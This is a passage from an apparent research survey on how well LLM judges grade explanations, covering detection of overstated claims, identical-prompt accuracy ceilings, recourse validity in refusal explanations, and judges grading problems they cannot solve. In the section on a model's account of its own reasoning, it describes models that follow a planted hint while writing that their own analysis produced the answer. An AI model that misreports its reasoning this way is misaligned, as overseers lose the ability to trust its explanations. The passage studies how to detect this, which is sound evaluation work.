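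The analysis included 96 style edits, which made a sentence more formal, reordered its clauses or changed its formatting. Chen and colleagues had also planned to test padding and elaboration, but the annotators agreed too rarely on whether these edits changed the claim. Some of the padding used phrases such as "as is well known", which seem empty but do assert something. S therefore doesn't cover added length, which changed verdicts in the padding tests described earlier.

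Each judge graded the sentences on a fixed scale, and the researchers set the cut-off that turned its grades into verdicts. They compared the judges at cut-offs where S was at least 0.90. The last column of the table shows how often a judge gave the same sentence the same grade when asked again.

| Judge | S | R | R, scope | R, strength | Same grade again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 | 0.41 |
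| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 | 0.68 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 | 0.98 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 | 0.97 |
| Mean | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 | |

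On average, the judges changed their verdicts after about 5.5% of style edits and 32% of content edits. They were clearly responding to content, but they missed about two-thirds of the content changes the annotators had confirmed. Even Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 44%.

The judges are only loosely matched, because 0.90 is a minimum and their values of S range from 0.906 to 0.979, a difference of about seven of the 96 style edits. This difference is too small to explain the gap between Haiku and Llama 4 Scout, but it matters for closer comparisons. Although Nemotron has a slightly higher R than Gemini, it changed its verdict after 9.4% of style edits, compared with 3.2% for Gemini, so we can't tell from the table which is the better judge.

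### Wider claims and stronger claims

All seven judges noticed widened scope more often than increased strength, although for Llama 4 Scout the difference was only 0.003. The mean difference was 0.121, with a 95% interval of 0.052 to 0.189. Changes in sentence length don't seem to explain the difference. The typical edit changed a sentence's length by about 5% in both groups, and the difference appeared both in edits that lengthened the sentence and in those that shortened it.

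The judges were most likely to notice a stronger quantifier, such as "all" for "some", or an extension to a neighbouring field (44.5% each). They were least likely to notice a removed hedge (21.0%) or an added intensifier (23.5%). Detection rates for scope edits and strength edits overlapped. For example, judges noticed deleted conditions, a strength edit, more often (37.9%) than a widened population, a scope edit (29.9%). Whether an edit changes scope or strength is therefore only a rough guide to whether judges will miss it, and the specific kind of edit is a better guide.

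The annotators agreed on strength edits about as often as scope edits (88.9% and 89.8%), so people did not find strength edits harder. However, they had an easier task than the judges, because they compared the two sentences side by side. A judge that grades one sentence at a time has to notice that "improves" is too strong without seeing the version with "may improve".

The low figure for removed hedges may be partly due to a bias against hedging. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested for this bias by adding phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to answers without changing whether they were correct. Llama 3 8B accepted 95.0% of one set of correct answers in their original form but only 47.8% with expressions of doubt. Llama 3 70B went from 94.8% to 91.8%. The judges were grading correctness against a reference answer, so they should have ignored this change of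 style.

Chen and colleagues treat the hedge as part of the claim, so removing it changes the content. A judge biased against hedges could fail both tests, by penalising an explanation that expresses doubt and by failing to penalise an edit that removes the doubt. Neither study gave the same judges both tests, so this link is a guess. The abstract of *A Judge Should Know What Changed* also says that demands for accuracy affect scope and strength in opposite directions, but the researchers did not measure this.

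### Does a more capable judge notice more?

The seven judges are small or inexpensive models, so the results don't show how a frontier model would do. Within this group, larger models didn't reliably notice more changes. Llama 4 Scout noticed the fewest, although it has far more total parameters than Mistral Small 3.2 (24 billion) or Nemotron 3 Nano (30 billion). Each model comes from a different developer, and the models differ in many ways besides size, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

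There is better evidence that sensitivity rises with a judge's accuracy on the task. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for testing judges and reports results for three of them. For judges that grade one answer at a time, the tool measures how often a harmful edit moves the verdict in the expected direction. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the most accurate judge and detected harmful edits most often. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna came second on both measures, and Gemma 3 4B came last. The order was the same on graded chatbot conversations and on maths problems, the two datasets with harmful edits.

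High accuracy did not guarantee high sensitivity to harmful edits. On the maths problems, Gemma graded 90% of the original answers correctly but detected only 9% to 10% of the harmful edits. DeepSeek graded 98% of the originals correctly and detected 49% to 68% of the harmful edits. A judge that accepts nearly everything can have high accuracy if most of the answers it grades are correct, which would explain Gemma's figures.

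More accurate judges were not consistently more resistant to style edits. In the chatbot conversations, Gemma changed its verdict least often (2.4% to 2.8%) and DeepSeek most often (11.7% to 12.2%). On the maths problems and a set of paired search answers, DeepSeek changed its verdict least often and Gemma most often. An evaluator who switches to a more accurate judge can reasonably expect it to detect more changes of content, but can't assume that style edits will affect it less. Even the first expectation is tentative, because it rests on only three judges.

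The two rates for the chatbot conversations are not directly comparable, because any drop in the grade counted as detecting a harmful edit, while a style edit counted against the judge only if it moved the grade by more than one point. Random variation could therefore produce some apparent detections, so subtracting one rate from the other would not give a fair net score.

A judge's sensitivity varies with the kind of error. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which appears in both studies, detected 65% to 69% of harmful edits in the chatbot conversations but only 24.5% of Chen and colleagues' content edits. The edits were very different. Hassell and colleagues sometimes added a requirement to the user's request that the existing answer did not meet, which is easier to spot than a missing "may". Yet DeepSeek detected none of the edits that broke a formatting requirement.

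### Repeated grades and random variation

Claude Haiku 4.5 detected the most content edits but was the least consistent when regrading the same sentence. It repeated its grade only 41% of the time, even at temperature 0, a setting meant to minimise randomness. Its high R may therefore be partly noise, since a judge whose grades vary between runs will sometimes change its verdict after a content edit by chance.

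However, noise should affect style edits too, and Haiku changed its verdict after only 8.3% of those. If random variation is about equally common for both kinds of edit, it can explain at most about 8 of the 56 points in Haiku's R. The low repeat figure is compatible with a high S because it compares raw grades, while S compares verdicts after the cut-off is applied. A grade can change without crossing the cut-off.

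Inconsistent grades are not a sign of sensitivity either. DeepSeek had the second-lowest repeat figure and a fairly low R, while Gemini repeated every grade and had the third-highest R. A judge that uses few values on the scale can also appear less sensitive than it is. GLM-4.7 Flash concentrated its grades on so few values that only two cut-offs were usable, so some of the changes it seemed to miss may have been too small to register.

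*JudgeSense* (2026) accounts for noise by measuring how often each of 25 judges agrees with its own verdicts when the instructions are reworded, and comparing this with its agreement when the prompt is identical. Within one model family, the number of parameters did not predict stability. The comparison can make a noisy judge look more stable than it is, though. One judge seemed less affected by rewording when it ran inside an agent harness (software that lets a model work through a task in several steps), because its agreement on identical prompts had fallen even more than its agreement on reworded ones. Reporting both agreement rates is therefore safer than reporting only the difference.

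A judge that gives consistent verdicts on repeated items can still be swayed by style. On the paired search answers, Gemma changed its verdict less than 0.5% of the time when an item was repeated, but 14% to 16% of the time when the style was edited.

### From edited claims to hallucinated explanations

The experiment with seven judges covers only part of the problem posed by explanations A and B. The style edits produced formal, reordered or reformatted sentences, none of them deliberately clumsy, so a judge with a high S might still penalize A's awkward wording. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) comes closer to testing this by inserting four true statements that interrupt the flow of the reasoning behind an answer. Almost every judge, including the stronger ones, became less likely to accept the answer. The added statements also made the reasoning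 less relevant, so the effect may not be due to fluency alone.

The content edits also differ from B's mistake. Chen and colleagues discarded pairs in which the facts differed, so they tested overstated claims, not invented ones. An overstated claim is still a hallucination, because the evidence doesn't support it, but it may be harder to notice than an invented reason.

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) damaged 2,400 answers in 22 ways, some of which introduced factual errors. On average, five judges missed the drop in quality in more than half of cases. This study tested whether judges respond to changes of content before Chen and colleagues did, although they say they know of no earlier test. Their contribution is to measure S and R together and to let people decide which edits should matter.

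Artificial errors can leave clues that a real hallucination would not. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to introduce more and more factual errors into correct answers while keeping them fluent. In one example, the date of the Declaration of Independence becomes August 5, 1776, but the text still calls the holiday the Fourth of July. A judge could spot this contradiction without knowing any history. The remark about savings in explanation B contains no such clue.

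The choice of model that writes the errors also matters. When Hassell and colleagues replaced this model with another, detection of harmful edits changed by 7.5 percentage points on average, while the rate at which style edits changed the verdict moved by only 0.5 points. R therefore partly measures how obvious the editing model's errors are.

Errors are also harder to find in a long explanation than in a single sentence. When Mittal and Arike showed judges a whole solution and asked them to find the illogical step, the judges flagged 88% to 94% of the altered solutions, but also 40% to 55% of the unaltered ones. They identified the right step in only 56% to 68% of the altered solutions.

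The judges were no better at noticing omissions. After the researchers deleted 70% of the steps in the middle part of each solution, the judges still rated its completeness at about 3 out of 4 on average. Some of the deleted steps may have been dispensable, but a judge this lenient could easily fail to notice when an explanation leaves out the real reason for a decision. The solutions were reasoning chains, which are closer to explanations than single claims are, but the study tested whether the steps were logical and complete, not whether they described how a model had reached its answer.

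*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) argues that a hallucination-detection score reflects both the detector and the benchmark used to test it. It distinguishes natural hallucinations from those that researchers provoke or construct. Natural hallucinations are closer to what a judge will see in use, but they usually come without the matching version that R requires, which differs only in the error. Researchers could create that version by removing the error. In the loan example, they would take B as the generator wrote it, delete only the remark about savings, and check whether the judge's faithfulness grade goes up.

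## What the judge is shown and what it is asked

Deleting the remark about savings from explanation B tests whether a judge responds to a false reason. But the judge can respond correctly only if it can tell that the reason is false, and sometimes it can't. If a judge sees exactly the same text in two situations, and the explanation is faithful in one but not in the other, it has to treat them alike. A more capable judge can't overcome this, because the prompt doesn't contain the information that distinguishes the two situations.

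### One letter from two lenders

Suppose two lenders refuse the same applicant and both send explanation B. Northbank looks only at income, like the lender in the original example. Southbank also requires savings worth three months of expenses, which the applicant doesn't have. The remark about savings is a hallucination in Northbank's letter and a real reason in Southbank's.

A judge that sees only the letter gets the same prompt in both cases. If it is deterministic, it gives both letters the same grade. If its grades vary between runs, each letter still has the same chance of getting any particular grade. Suppose 70% of letters with this wording come from lenders like Southbank, and the judge calls such a letter faithful with probability r. Its accuracy is then

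0.7r + 0.3(1 − r) = 0.3 + 0.4r,

which never exceeds 70%. The judge does best by calling all of these letters faithful, which means passing every hallucination among them.

AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random good item above a random bad one, with ties counting as half, has a similar ceiling. Among all pairs of one faithful and one unfaithful explanation, let q be the share whose two prompts are identical. The judge gets half credit on those pairs and at most full credit on the rest, so its AUROC can't exceed 1 − q/2. If q is 0.4, the ceiling is 0.8 for any judge.

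Adding the decision record helps only if it contains what differs between the two cases. The applicant's income and savings are the same at both banks, so adding those figures leaves the prompts identical. Adding the lender's rule makes the prompts different, because Northbank's rule doesn't mention savings. The judge still needs the figures to check B's other claim, that the applicant's income is below the limit. Before choosing a judge, an evaluator can look for this problem by trying to invent two cases that produce the same prompt but deserve different grades.

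A longer prompt doesn't necessarily contain the missing information, and it can make a judge worse. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* found that weak judges shown the generator's reasoning along with its answer often accepted wrong answers when the reasoning was fluent. Strong judges could use the reasoning as evidence to some extent, but reasoning that seemed high-quality misled them too. The generator's reasoning itself needs checking, so it doesn't give the judge a standard to check against, as the lender's rule does.

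### A model's account of its own reasoning

When a model explains its own answer, the judge usually has no record of how the model reached it. Suppose a question comes with a note that a professor favours answer B, and the model writes that the professor suggested B and that its own analysis also led to B. A model that worked out B independently might write this, but so might one that would have chosen C without the note. The judge would see the same question, reasoning and answer in both cases, so it couldn't tell which model relied on the professor.

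Running the model again without the note would help. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) used this kind of comparison. Twelve models answered questions with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer, and Young kept the 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. Three classifiers then assessed whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint as a factor.

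A set of 38 search patterns classified 74.4% of the cases as faithful, though this figure is uncertain because the paper's separate rates for each kind of hint average about 82%. When a panel of three LLM judges reviewed the cases that the patterns had missed, the figure rose to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, judging alone, classified only 69.7% as faithful. The choice of classifier also changed how the models ranked. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the twelve according to the patterns and panel, but seventh according to Sonnet.

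Much of the disagreement came from what the classifiers counted as an acknowledgement. The search patterns looked for any mention of the hint, while Sonnet was asked whether the model had presented the hint as a reason for its answer. In the professor example, the patterns classify the reasoning as faithful because it mentions the hint, while Sonnet classifies it as unfaithful because the model attributes its answer to its own analysis. For social hints like this one, the patterns and panel classified 97.3% of cases as faithful and Sonnet classified 53.9% as faithful. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.06. For another kind of hint, the two rates were within 3 points of each other.

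Young considers both readings defensible and had no human labels to decide between them. Agreeing on one definition would make the figures comparable, but as Young notes, all three classifiers read only the visible text, so they can't establish whether the model's internal process relied on the hint. The comparison run shows that the hint affected the answer, but not how. The model may have copied the answer, or the hint may have led it into a different calculation.

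Even the narrower question of what the text acknowledges is hard for a judge. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) used an LLM judge to identify reasoning that explicitly stated that a hint had influenced the answer. The judge matched human annotations 80% of the time, although everything it needed was in the text. The paper also argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. If so, a judge that read every text perfectly could still give the wrong grade for faithfulness.

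### When a true reason is not enough

Explanations of external decisions are easier to grade, because the evaluator can often give the judge both the rule and the facts of the case. But the evaluator can still ask the judge the wrong question. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family that applies for public housing in the United States. Federal rules bar the family for two reasons: its net assets exceed $100,000, and it owns a home that is suitable to live in. Gemma-4-12B, a fairly small model from Google, was given the rules and the application. It explained that the family's assets were over the limit and cited the correct regulation.

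The explanation is true, but a family that acted on it by bringing its assets under the limit would be refused again because of the home. The test from the loan example, changing one fact to see whether the decision changes, also fails here. The family would still be refused if it only reduced its assets or only gave up the home, so each of the two real reasons would appear to have had no influence.

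Arunkumar V calls the missing property "recourse validity". An explanation has it if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision while everything else stays the same. Facts about what the person is asking for don't count as changeable, because applying for a different grant wouldn't get them the one they were denied.

A reason here means a minimal set of facts that is enough for a refusal, given what the person has asked for. An explanation is recourse-valid exactly when it cites at least one changeable fact from every reason. If it misses a reason entirely, the person can change everything it cites and that reason will still block the request. Conversely, if no change to the cited facts can help, the remaining facts must be enough for a refusal, so they contain a reason that the explanation missed. In the housing case the reasons are {assets} and {home}, so an explanation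 is recourse-valid if it cites both facts but not if it cites only assets.

Because the rules are explicit, a program can check this exactly. Arunkumar V built such a program, an oracle, for seven rule systems. Three cover US food assistance, public housing and student aid, and four control access to documents, code and computing resources. In six of the systems, 95% to 100% of the refusals with two or more reasons had no single correct reason that was enough on its own. In the seventh, which covers code repositories, the reasons all shared a fact about the person's role, so citing any one of them was enough.

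Twenty models then wrote explanations of sampled refusals. In the default condition, the models saw the request, the decision and the policy, and had to write two to four sentences for an audit log. Another model extracted the facts each explanation cited, and the oracle checked whether changing those facts could reverse the decision. On refusals with several reasons, the share of recourse-valid explanations ranged from 23% for Gemma-3-12B to 99% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

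### Three questions for the same judges

Three of these models also served as judges: GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI, Gemma-4-31B from Google and Qwen3.8-27B from Alibaba. Each graded 2,800 explanations of refusals that had several reasons, 20 for every combination of generator and rule system. The prompt contained the facts of the case, the policy, the decision, the explanation, and what the person could not change about the request.

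The judges rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on three questions: whether the stated reasons were true of the case, whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts named as reasons, and how good the explanation was overall for the person refused. The AUROC figures measure how well each rating separated recourse-valid explanations from the others.

| Judge | Rated 4 or 5 for correct reasons | AUROC, correct reasons | AUROC, acting on it would work | AUROC, overall quality |
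|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

All three judges approved most of the explanations on correctness, and their ratings were weak predictors of which ones would help. Even the AUROC of 0.62 overstates how well the ratings predicted this. Among explanations by the same generator, the AUROC fell to between 0.51 and 0.55, so much of the small advantage over chance came from differences between generators.

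A better judge would not have fixed the problem with this question. Suppose two families both have assets over the limit, but only one owns a home. Both receive the explanation about assets, which is recourse-valid for the family without a home and useless to the other. The correct answer to "Are the reasons true?" is the same for both, so a flawless judge would give both explanations a 5. The two prompts differ here, unlike those for the Northbank and Southbank letters, but the difference does not affect the answer.

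The oracle's results confirm this. Arunkumar V used it to check whether each explanation disclosed a reason that the rule system had actually applied, which is a computed version of the correctness question. On refusals with several reasons, this check had an AUROC of 0.49 for recourse validity, no better than chance. On refusals with a single reason, where naming the true reason is normally all that recourse requires, it reached 0.93 for the smaller open models. An evaluator who validated the correctness question only on single-reason refusals would have good grounds to trust it, but it would be almost useless on refusals with several reasons.

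The question about acting on the explanation has different correct answers for the two families, and the judges also differed widely on it. Luna's AUROC of 0.97 means it ranked a random valid explanation above a random invalid one 97% of the time, counting ties as half. Luna's average ratings put the 20 generators in almost the same order as the oracle did (rank correlation 0.99), and so did Gemma's (0.98).

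Qwen did much worse on the same question, with an AUROC of 0.67. Counting the facts that each explanation cited had an AUROC of 0.75. The comparison is rough because the count was tested on the larger set of explanations from which the judges' sample came, but it suggests that Qwen was not reliably working through the rules. Luna and Gemma did far better than 0.75, so it is unlikely that they succeeded just by rewarding explanations with more facts.

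The three judges looked similar on the correctness question, so an evaluator who asked only that question would have had little reason to choose between them. Mittal and Arike, working with altered reasoning chains, also found that the ranking of judges depended on the task. Nor did a model's skill at writing explanations precisely predict its skill at judging them. Gemma-4-31B wrote recourse-valid explanations more often than Luna (97% against 92%) but was slightly worse at recognising them.

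The high scores for overall quality warrant more caution because the judges gave that rating immediately after considering whether the advice would work, which may have influenced it. Arunkumar V tested this by asking Luna one question at a time about 700 of the explanations. The score for the outcome question barely changed (0.97, against 0.96 in the joint prompt), but the quality score fell from 0.94 to 0.89. It perhaps stayed high because the question specified quality "for the person who was denied", and a generic request to rate an explanation's quality might not do as well. The test was not repeated with Gemma or Qwen, so it is unknown how much the order of the questions affected their quality ratings.

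Three judges are too few to establish how accuracy changes with capability. All three had written some of the explanations they graded, but leaving out each judge's own texts changed no AUROC by more than 0.005. The oracle's verdicts depend on a language model extracting the cited facts correctly. The study's only author labelled 200 explanations by hand, and these labels led to the same recourse verdict as the extracted facts in 95% of cases. A check by one annotator is weak evidence, but an error rate near 5% could not explain the gap between Luna and Qwen.

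Recourse validity is also a generous standard. An explanation meets it if some change to the cited facts would work, even if the explanation doesn't say which change to make. In one test, three generators had to tell the person exactly what to change, and a program applied their advice as written. When the explanation was recourse-valid, the advice succeeded only 59% to 64% of the time. An explanation can also meet the standard by citing facts that nobody could reasonably expect a person to change, such as citizenship. A judge that matches the oracle can therefore still approve advice that a real applicant couldn't use.

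The prompt gave the judges everything they needed, including the policy, so the experiment doesn't show how they would grade without the policy. When Gemma-4-31B wrote explanations, it gave valid recourse in 97% of refusals with several reasons if it saw the policy and in 58% if it didn't. For public housing, the figure fell from 100% to 15%. A judge without the policy would lack the same information.

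### Grading whether a justification is complete

One might try to catch the missing home by asking the judge whether an explanation is complete. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well judges assess completeness when a model applies written rules to a case. In one example, two pieces of reasoning correctly reject a claim, but only one justifies the decision properly. It recognises that a missed deadline was validly waived, and rejects the claim because the policy doesn't cover it. The other relies on the missed deadline and overlooks the waiver.

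The researchers compared 14 LLM judges and three models trained to score text. The judges saw the task, the reasoning and the decision, but not the reference list of grounds that a complete justification must contain. Across all responses, GPT-5.6 Sol was the best judge, with an AUROC of 0.70. When the researchers included only responses with the correct answer, its AUROC fell to 0.53, and no judge or scoring model exceeded 0.58. Most of Sol's apparent ability to recognise complete justifications seems to have come from noticing wrong answers.

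Missing information doesn't fully explain this result. Zhao and colleagues trained two more scoring models from the same 9-billion-parameter base model and gave them the same text. One was trained on labels for whether the answer was correct, and the other on labels for whether the justification was complete. Among correct answers, the first model had an AUROC of 0.59 for completeness and the second had 0.69, so the text contained some evidence of completeness that the existing judges weren't using. Label errors may also partly explain why neither model reached a perfect AUROC of 1, since the labels matched human review in only 84.2% of 360 sampled responses.

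Judges did much better in the recourse experiment, though the tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison. They may have done better because a judge can work out from the rules whether a particular change would reverse a decision, whereas completeness in *RGDT-Bench* depends on the required grounds in a reference that the judge can't see. Arunkumar V found that 23% of recourse-valid explanations left out at least one reason. An explanation can also name every reason but offer no practical way forward, if the reasons rest on facts the person can't change. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether completeness or recourse matters before writing the question.

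### Understanding and trust as criteria

Many evaluations use questions about how an explanation seems to its reader. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o, a Mistral model and 38 people on such questions. The explanations concerned a small neural network that classified irises as one of two species from four flower measurements.

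The judges saw six flowers under three conditions. In one, the explanation came from LIME, a method that varies the input slightly and fits a simple model to estimate how much each measurement influenced the classification. In another, the explanation consisted of similar flowers from the training data, and in the third there was no explanation. Each judge predicted the species and then rated the explanation from 1 to 5 for understandability, satisfaction, completeness, usefulness and trustworthiness. The researchers collected 38 responses from each language model to match the number of people.

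All three kinds of judge gave significantly different ratings when there was no explanation, and Wang and colleagues report that the language models correctly identified this condition as the worst. Results were less consistent for closer comparisons. The table shows how many of the five ratings differed significantly between each language model and the human judges.

| Explanation | GPT-4o and people | Mistral and people |
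|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Similar flowers | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| None | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

GPT-4o's ratings resembled the human judges' ratings on LIME, and Mistral's resembled them on similar flowers, so neither model could replace people across the whole study. Zeros in the table are weak evidence of agreement, because a study with 38 people can miss modest differences. Both models also rated LIME differently from similar flowers on most or all of the criteria, while the people's ratings of the two didn't differ significantly on any. The researchers conclude that LLM judges are not ready to replace human ones.

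For understandability, the F statistic was 5,385 for GPT-4o and 23 for people. This statistic compares variation between the conditions with variation within them, and GPT-4o's 38 responses were repeated runs of one model, which naturally vary less than 38 different people do. The large value is therefore evidence that GPT-4o's responses are reliable, but not that they are valid.

The species predictions were meant to measure the explanations objectively, on the assumption that a good explanation should help a judge predict correctly. The type of explanation made no significant difference to GPT-4o's accuracy, although it did for Mistral and for people. The prompt told the judge to rely only on the explanation, but it also included the flower's measurements and the average measurements for each species. In the paper's example, the flower's petals are 5.6 cm long, exactly the average for one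 species and well above the 4.3 cm average for the other. GPT-4o may have predicted the species by comparing these numbers. If so, its accuracy reflects the measurements in the prompt rather than the explanations, which is a problem for any test that grades explanations by prediction.

None of the five ratings measured whether the explanation matched what the neural network had computed, and the judges had no access to the network. One of the statements they rated, "I trust this explanation to guide my decision-making process", is about plausibility. The study also used only explanations that pointed to the correct species, so it couldn't show whether a judge would mark down a misleading one. A harder version could swap the LIME tables between flowers of the same species. The format would stay the same and the table would still favour the right species, but its weights would describe a different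 flower, and a judge without access to the network might have no way to notice.

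## Grading explanations that the judge could not have written

A judge with the policy, source or case file in its prompt still has to work out whether an explanation agrees with that document. Evaluators often use a cheap judge to grade explanations of problems it couldn't solve. Being able to solve the problem helps a great deal, but a judge that can't solve it can sometimes still grade the explanation if it has a correct answer, or if the explanation breaks the problem into steps that are easy to check.

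### Why checking can be easier than solving

An explanation can supply the steps that were hard to find, so a judge that would never have found a proof may still be able to confirm that each line follows from the lines before it. Similarly, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some searching, but checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication.

A judge can grade an explanation it could not have written only if the explanation states every step that the result depends on. Each step has to be simple enough for the judge to check, and the judge needs the facts that the steps use.

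*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) includes an accounting question that shows how a judge can lack a fact. On April 1, 2023, a woman leases telephones for two years, paying $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each year. The question asks how the lease affects her 2023 accounts under IFRS 16, an international accounting standard. The standard allows a simplified treatment for leases of up to 12 months and for low-value assets. The reference answer applies this treatment and spreads the $21,000 total evenly over the two years, which gives $10,500 a year and $7,875 for the nine months from April to December.

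Suppose a generator instead writes that the simplified treatment is unavailable because the lease lasts longer than 12 months, and then works through the more complicated treatment without an arithmetic mistake. A judge that doesn't know about the low-value exemption could check every calculation and find nothing wrong.

Other errors are detectable but easy to miss. Suppose an explanation has the right accounting treatment but counts April to December as eight months instead of nine, which gives $7,000. The judge can catch this without accounting knowledge, but only if it counts the months itself. If it accepts the eight-month figure and checks only that 10,500 × 8/12 = 7,000, it will approve the explanation.

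Long arguments give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly objects to each correct step with a 2% chance, independently, it will object to at least one step in 45% of flawless 30-step arguments. Making the judge more lenient reduces these false alarms but lets more real errors through. In *C2-Faith*, the judges detected most illogical steps when they examined one step at a time, but they raised false alarms and missed real errors when they examined whole solutions.

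Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, gave three language models the exam for candidates to Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes about public contracts. In one part, candidates have two hours to write a judgment on a case. None of the models passed this part, and an LLM judge's assessments often diverged from those of the official examining committee. With three models and one exam, the study is only an example of the problem, and it doesn't show whether the disagreement came from the length of the texts, the legal knowledge they required or something else.

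### JudgeBench and MT-Bench

MT-Bench records people's preferences, while JudgeBench labels answers by objective correctness. JudgeBench has 350 items covering mathematics, coding, creative writing and analysis. Norman and colleagues ran the same 21 judges on both benchmarks. The table shows eight of them, including those with the highest and lowest kappa on each benchmark.

| Judge | MT-Bench agreement | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench agreement | JudgeBench kappa |
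|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.849 | 0.511 | 0.964 | 0.841 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.848 | 0.489 | 0.956 | 0.875 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.843 | 0.440 | 0.817 | 0.633 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.841 | 0.465 | 0.664 | 0.283 |
| GPT-4o | 0.832 | 0.451 | 0.667 | 0.309 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.828 | 0.430 | 0.868 | 0.715 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.803 | 0.392 | 0.656 | 0.271 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.788 | 0.376 | 0.696 | 0.372 |

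Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.6 agree with the MT-Bench labels almost equally often, but Opus judges about 96% of JudgeBench items correctly and Llama 66%. Llama falls from 5th of the 21 judges on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax-M2.7 rises from 17th to 5th. An evaluator who chose between Llama and MiniMax by their MT-Bench results would pick the one that is much worse at recognising correct answers.

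Kappa subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

When a judge chooses between two equally likely answers, agreement by chance is 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4's agreement on JudgeBench was 0.817, so its agreement corrected for chance is (0.817 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.634, and the reported value is 0.633. The judge achieved about 63% of the possible improvement over guessing.

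The same calculation does not work for MT-Bench. Its labels include ties, and if people used the three labels equally often, chance agreement would be about a third. Sonnet's agreement of 0.843 would then give a kappa of about 0.76, but the reported kappa is 0.440. The agreement figure excludes items that people labelled as ties, while kappa apparently includes them. The gap between the two columns therefore doesn't reflect chance agreement alone, although Norman and colleagues treat it as if it did.

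Across all 21 judges, kappa ranges from 0.376 to 0.511 on MT-Bench and from 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench. The range may be wider on JudgeBench because many judges can recognise the features people like in an answer, but fewer can work out which answer is right. The narrow range on MT-Bench may also reflect disagreement among the human raters, because even an excellent judge can't match inconsistent labels.

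Llama and GPT-4o-mini also relied more on the order of the answers when the items were harder. Swapping the two answers changed Llama's verdict on 7.7% of MT-Bench items and 25.3% of the harder JudgeBench items. The figure rose from 12.7% to 38.0% for GPT-4o-mini but fell from 3.8% to 2.2% for Opus. We would expect this if Llama and GPT-4o-mini often could not tell which answer was correct.

The standard error of Llama's score on JudgeBench is about 2.5 percentage points, so the benchmark's small size can't explain a gap of 29 points. A more serious limitation is that the judges ran with little or no built-in reasoning and might have done better if they could work through the problems first. The study also didn't record whether each judge could solve the items itself, so it can't show that this ability explains the differences.

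### Questions that the judge cannot answer

Krumdick and colleagues tested models on both answering questions and grading answers. They used 160 questions with reference answers written by finance professionals, plus 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six language models each answered every question, and experts marked the 1,200 answers, counting an answer as wrong if any part was wrong. Five of the models then served as judges, so the researchers could compare each judge's grading on questions it had answered correctly with its grading on those it had answered incorrectly.

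The table shows each judge's kappa with the experts on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer.

| Judge | Questions it got right, no reference | Questions it got wrong, no reference | Questions it got wrong, own reference | Questions it got wrong, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
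| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, every judge agreed less with the experts on questions it had got wrong. The results were similar when judges graded one answer at a time. Difficulty alone can't explain the drop, because with a human reference Llama did about as well on the questions it had got wrong (0.92) as on those it had got right (0.93). Difficulty may still explain part of it, since a question that is hard to answer is probably also hard to grade.

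GPT-4o and Llama still graded better than chance on questions they couldn't answer, but Phi-4 did not. The results for GPT-4o and Llama give some support to the idea that checking is easier than solving. Even for these two, a kappa of 0.30 or 0.39 is too low to justify relying on the judge's verdict for a single answer.

Asking the judge to write its own reference helped when it could answer the question. GPT-4o's kappa rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly, but fell from 0.30 to 0.16 on those it had got wrong. Self-written references are therefore risky for the hardest questions, where the judge is most likely to compare a correct answer with its own mistake.

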